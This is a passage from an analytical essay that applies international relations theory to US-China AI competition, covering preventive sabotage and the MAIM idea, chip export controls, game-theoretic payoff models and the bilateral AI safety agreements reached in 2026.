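
Nuclear weapons also protect some things better than others. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state will bid high to save itself, but perhaps not to keep a remote island or defend a partner. An AI lead might therefore help in a limited conflict, including one over Taiwan, without making it safe to attack the other power's homeland.

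### Acting before the lead exists

A state that expects to fall behind may act before its rival has a usable lead. Suppose A and B again divide a prize of 100, and each has an even chance in a war that would cost both sides 10. Peace gives A 50 and war gives it 40, so it keeps the peace. But A fears that an AI breakthrough would raise B's chance of winning to 80 per cent. B could then expect 70 from a war, so A would have to concede 70 to avoid one, keeping only 30. If A thinks the breakthrough is more likely than not, it expects less than 40 from waiting and does better to fight now.

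B could reassure A by promising to keep dividing the prize equally, but under anarchy nobody could hold B to the promise. A's decision also depends on what it believes about the breakthrough, which may never happen. Mueller made the same point about AGI, arguing that leaders' beliefs affect the risk of an attack more than the technology's true potential does. So even if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, a government that disagrees with him might still launch a preventive attack.

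If the war would be nuclear, A has good reason not to start it. Sabotage would harm A less than war. Suppose A can halve the chance of a breakthrough by damaging B's AI project, and doing so lowers A's own payoff by 2. If B does not retaliate, sabotage is worthwhile whenever A thinks the chance of a breakthrough is above 20 per cent.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to act in this way. They argue that a rival's bid for AI dominance threatens a state's survival whether the rival controls its AI or loses control of it, so the threatened state will try to stop the project. It might begin with spying and secret tampering, then move on to open cyberattacks and, if these failed, missile strikes on data centres. They expect the prospect of such attacks to deter states from bidding for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual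 assured destruction, and claim that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

They doubt that a state could protect its project. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it, and rivals could attack it during construction.

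*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI also progresses through better algorithms and hardware, which attacks on individual projects would not stop. If developers learned to resist hacking and sabotage, a rival could stop them only with missiles, which would make the situation highly unstable. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power's territory, so the risk of retaliation that makes invasion so dangerous would also make the threat of a strike hard to believe.

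Secret sabotage may have the opposite weakness of being too tempting. It can be cheap, and the victim may not know whom to punish. A state could also mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger and propose inspections, agreed steps of escalation and data centres far from cities. These measures require rivals to cooperate a good deal while threatening each other.

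*Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These examples show that serious people consider preventive attacks, but neither attack took place, and both rivals became nuclear powers. Mueller also notes that China might prefer to let American companies go first, steal what they learn and apply it faster. If the gap is a few months, that could be a better option than sabotage.

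Critics disagree about what to do instead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurances in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become resilient to any outcome, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Sarah Kreps argued in the 2025 collection that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage replied in effect that speed makes companies and governments careless. In the example, Kreps's proposal helps if openness convinces A that no breakthrough is coming, but it could make matters worse if A learns that one is close.

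### Two competitors or many?

The examples above have only two states, and Snidal found that a rival's larger gain matters less when a state has other rivals that the deal leaves behind. For AI, the result depends on which countries Washington worries about. Suppose it divided its concern among foreign countries according to their AI computing power. China has about 10 of the 28 per cent that lies outside the United States, so its share s would be about 0.36, below the 0.4 needed for refusal. The United States would then accept the 2-and-5 deal whatever weight r it put on relative gains. If Washington worried only about countries that can build models near the frontier, China's share would be close to 1, and the United States would refuse once r exceeded about 0.4.

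The second count is probably closer to how American officials think. Much of the remaining computing power is likely to be in friendly countries or to belong to American companies, so it would not make a Chinese gain seem less threatening. Snidal's argument therefore gives little reason for optimism about relations between the two governments.

There are many more competitors if companies count. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*, name Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba among the Chinese firms advancing new models. Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. But a company is not a rival state in Snidal's sense. Washington does not fear a military attack from a company such as Google, and it might be able to take over a company's technology in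 an emergency. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may doubt that it could, in which case an American company's lead would frighten them less.

Companies also make the race harder to stop, because they compete with firms in their own country as well as abroad. Brundage argues that this competition already leads them to cut corners on safety. Even if two governments stopped fearing each other, they would still have to restrain their companies.

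A country trying to turn a lead in AI into world domination would have to contend with every state that has nuclear weapons, and most of those states are far from the frontier of AI. Even if it managed to disarm China, it still could not dictate terms to Russia.

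## Why restrict chips, and which AI agreements could rivals still accept?

The United States has far more AI computing power than China partly because it refuses to sell China its best chips. Compute controls are government limits on a rival's access to advanced AI chips, chip-making tools or rented computing power. They cost American companies sales, and the US government accepts that loss to slow China down. These controls fit Grieco's case of a state that turns down a profitable deal because of what its partner would gain as closely as anything in the AI race.

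### How the controls developed

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The following month the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account of the policy, describes how the rules drew in Japan and the Netherlands and later covered many more Chinese companies.

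Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with US export limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration blocked its sale to China too. In December the administration said Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, subject to a 25 per cent fee (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*).

Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres without importing any. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict such rentals, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence.

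Congress may go further. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The main bill would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Washington could still approve H200 sales case by case.

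### Is it worth refusing to sell?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for tighter controls in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier. He expected that building AI better than people at almost everything would take millions of chips. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and could use it to extend their lead. He didn't think DeepSeek's efficiency undermined this argument. He considered its model to be on the same curve of progress as everyone else's, according to *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025). Amodei has a commercial interest in the policy because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so his argument deserves scrutiny.

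Critics reply that China will get the computing power anyway. Suppose a chip sale is worth 2 to the United States and 5 to China. If China has no other source, the United States refuses when r, the relative-gains weight, is above 0.4. If Chinese factories could instead supply chips worth 2 to China, the United States would still give up 2 by refusing but would hold China back by only 3, so the threshold rises to about 0.67. Once Chinese factories can replace 3 of the 5 units, the United States does better to sell at any r below 1.

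The controls may bring that day closer by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was "many years behind". If he is right on both points, Beijing is passing up chips that would help it now, presumably to protect its position by not depending on a supplier that can cut it off.

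Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, accept that the controls have slowed China but think it will still get very powerful AI, only later. Amodei could agree with most of that. They disagree about the value of a few years' delay, which is large if AI is about to start improving itself quickly and modest if it isn't.

The Cairo Review essay puts the cost of disrupting the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars. This figure is hard to check because nobody knows what the companies would otherwise have sold. China also retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which the essay predicted would halt production at some electric car makers.

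Goldstein and Salib worry more about what happens if the policy succeeds. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent at the beginning, should run. If both are at the starting line, they should call the race off. Goldstein and Salib therefore see a close contest as a reason for the United States and China to cooperate. A clear lead would tempt the leader to use it before the other side caught up, and might tempt the other side to attack first. By this reasoning, the better the chip controls work, the less reason Washington has to cooperate.

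Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes most of the advanced chips. The Cairo Review essay suggests that if Beijing believed American companies were using these chips to get close to AGI, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not.

### What have the controls done?

China has a small fraction of America's computing power, but its best models trail America's by only months. This is the pattern to expect if the controls had worked well on chips and much less well on models. It isn't proof, because American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones on chips even without the controls.

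Brundage and Werner think the controls also pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently, with DeepSeek as the main example. Babic and Wong quote Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, as saying the controls significantly slowed the growth of China's chipmaking. Both effects could be real. A company with fewer chips has more reason to economise, but it might still have built a better model with more.

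The November restrictions may provide better evidence because they threaten computing power that Chinese companies have been able to rent abroad. If those companies then release new models more slowly, it will be much harder to argue that the controls don't affect models.

### Relative gains or domestic politics?

Sullivan's speech shares Grieco's concern with relative gains but goes further. Grieco's defensive positionalists mainly want to avoid falling behind, whereas Sullivan wanted the largest lead available. Chip sales do fit Grieco's conditions for high sensitivity to relative gains, because China is a long-standing rival, the stakes include security, and computing power is useful in almost every field.

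Officials have also justified the controls on military grounds, including the use of supercomputers to model weapons. This is closer to Powell's argument that states worry about a rival's gains because the rival might use them in a war. The Cairo Review essay objects that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no ties to the army. That would not reassure a state in Powell's model, because a government can turn civilian wealth into weapons. A better objection is that nuclear weapons already make war between the two countries extremely destructive, so states in Powell's model would have little reason to fear a gap, except in a limited conflict or in cyberattacks. Bessent raised the risk of cyberattacks when he defended the American lead as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using to hack.

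Neither theory explains why the same administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed the better H200 in December, since China was no less of a rival by then and war with it was no more costly. Domestic interests explain the decisions better, because Nvidia wanted the sales and the government wanted the fee. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reports that both companies lobbied the White House to soften the restrictions in the defence bill. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress increasingly favoured limits, after spying allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive (The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)). The allegations changed the politics of chip sales without changing the chips' military value to China.

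Concern for relative gains seems to explain which chips Washington restricts better than when it changes the restrictions. It has been willing to allow sales of an older chip while holding back the newest. The fee could make the gains from the sale less uneven. If Chinese buyers paid it through higher prices, and this moved half a unit to the United States, the split would become 2.5 for the United States and 4.5 for China, and the threshold for refusal would rise from 0.4 to about 0.56. If Nvidia paid it out of its own revenue, the fee would only move money within the United States.

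Supporters of chip sales can also appeal to relative position. Babic and Wong argue that the United States gains leverage when other countries depend on its technology. An official who cares only about staying ahead of China could therefore favour either selling chips or restricting them, so it is difficult to infer motives from what officials say.

### Is AI safety a stag hunt?

Babic and Wong think AI competition is more like a stag hunt, in which cooperation depends on trust, than a race. They base this partly on the fact that many people can use an AI model at once, while its owner can still exclude some of them. But these features don't determine whether a government would rather hold back or race. To work that out, we need to compare the payoffs.

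The following numbers are an invented illustration. Each cell gives the state's own payoff first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **State races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state gets 4 from mutual restraint and 3 from racing alone, which leaves its rival with nothing. If both states care only about their own payoffs, the game is a stag hunt. If each instead subtracts r times its rival's payoff from its own, mutual restraint is worth 4 − 4r, while racing alone is still worth 3. Once r exceeds 1/4, a state does better by racing even if it is sure its rival will hold back. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, although the material payoffs are the same.

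Suppose instead that racing creates a danger for everyone, which cuts the payoff from racing alone to 1 and from mutual racing to 0.5. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint until r exceeds 3/4. The danger also reduces how much the states have to trust each other:

| Relative-gains weight (r) | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back | The same, with the shared danger |
|---|---|---|
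| 0 | 67% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 21% |
| 0.5 | no confidence is enough | 43% |

So a serious common danger can make rivals cooperate even if they care a lot about relative gains, but only if they believe in the danger. A government that thinks it is exaggerated is still playing the first game, whatever its scientists tell it, and the other government has to take that into account.

The second version also assumes that the state that holds back suffers no further loss when its rival's AI goes wrong. If an accident cost it 1 unit as well, the threshold would fall from 3/4 to 3/5, because a state that cares about relative gains counts its rival's loss partly as a gain for itself. Babic and Wong are most convincing about mistakes that both countries want to prevent, such as a conflict that starts because one side overestimates a threat, but less so about AI as a whole, which includes many things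 that a country would want for itself but not for its rival.

### Which agreements pay most evenly?

Governments can cooperate on some AI issues and not others. Possible agreements differ considerably in who would gain from them, though the rankings here are rough judgments.

| Agreement | How evenly it pays | What could shift power |
|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Fairly evenly | An alert reveals a weakness |
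| Testing standards | Fairly evenly | Test results reveal what a model can do |
| Shared safety research | Depends on the research | Some methods also make AI more capable |
| Limits on training | Depends on where the limit is | A limit can preserve a lead or erase it |
| Chip sales | Unevenly | The buyer keeps the computing power |

Incident alerts help both sides avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. Writing from Tsinghua University in China, Xiao warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate operation and that governments would have little time to decide. But the country that sends an alert has to admit that something has gone wrong, so it may be tempted to keep quiet.

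Agreeing on testing standards resembles Snidal's case in which states want a common standard and neither gains much by deviating from it. The risk of sharing research depends on what the countries share. A test for whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon reveals little to a rival, but a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably is also useful to an army, and the country that is behind would probably learn more from the exchange.

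A limit on training is the most difficult agreement to design. If both countries had to stop at today's models, China would stay months behind the United States, whereas a cap at some higher level of ability would let it eventually catch up. The United States would prefer the first version and China the second, so each could hold out for its own terms even if both wanted a limit.

Goldstein and Salib propose to avoid this with a joint AI laboratory, in which the two governments would share control and profits equally. This would divide the gains evenly from the start, but each government would still have to be sure that the other wasn't secretly building something better. Goldstein and Salib think very large computing facilities would be hard to hide. Brundage and Werner also expect verification to rely on tracking computing power.

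### When inspections give too much away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why such agreements often fail. A state will accept limits on its weapons only if it can check that its rival is complying. But inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn where the weapons are, how they work and how to destroy them. If the rival could use that knowledge to gain a military advantage, the inspected state is safer without the agreement. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars and in the Cold War.

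In the first stag-hunt table, with r at 0.5, each state gets 2 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, and 1 if both race. Suppose a state's rival will race too if inspectors catch the state racing. Inspectors then have to catch at least half of all cheating to make it unattractive. But mutual restraint is worth only 1 more to each state than mutual racing, so a state will prefer to race if inspections that thorough expose secrets whose loss lowers its payoff by more than 1.

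Some AI inspections would reveal much more than others. Counting chips or measuring a data centre's electricity use shows roughly how much computing a country can do. Checking what it is training could require access to the code, the data or the model's weights, and a rival that copied the weights would have the model. Even a list of data centres would be useful to a government planning sabotage. Rivals are therefore more likely to accept limits that inspectors can check from outside, but a country might evade these limits by finding more efficient ways to train models.

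The chance to inspect a rival can also be a reason to talk. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former US officials argued in July 2026 that AI safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Because this argument is public, Chinese officials may be more careful about what they say.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

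Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the system that September and that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

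Within a week the two presidents had agreed to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese account, which matches the American one except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence". Officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

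In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The two countries have not committed to slowing development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

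After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi's call to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit.

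Chinese officials have been warmer about cooperation in public. Xi said in September that China and the United States compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate (People's Daily Online, *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties*, 2026). Xiao thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic while trust is so low, and recommends small steps such as exchanges on safety testing, exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. Beijing also has an interest in weakening the controls. In July it denounced the chip measures in the American defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

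The Cairo Review essay predicted that the controls would prevent progress on an international safety regime. That now looks too pessimistic about talks between the two governments, which went ahead while the controls were in force. But an alert channel is much more limited than the global framework the essay referred to.

The two countries have so far agreed on measures that benefit both fairly evenly, as a theory of relative gains would predict. But these measures also require little sacrifice. Neither country has to give up chips, models or research time to answer a call about an accident, so two governments that cared only about their own gains would probably have agreed to them too.
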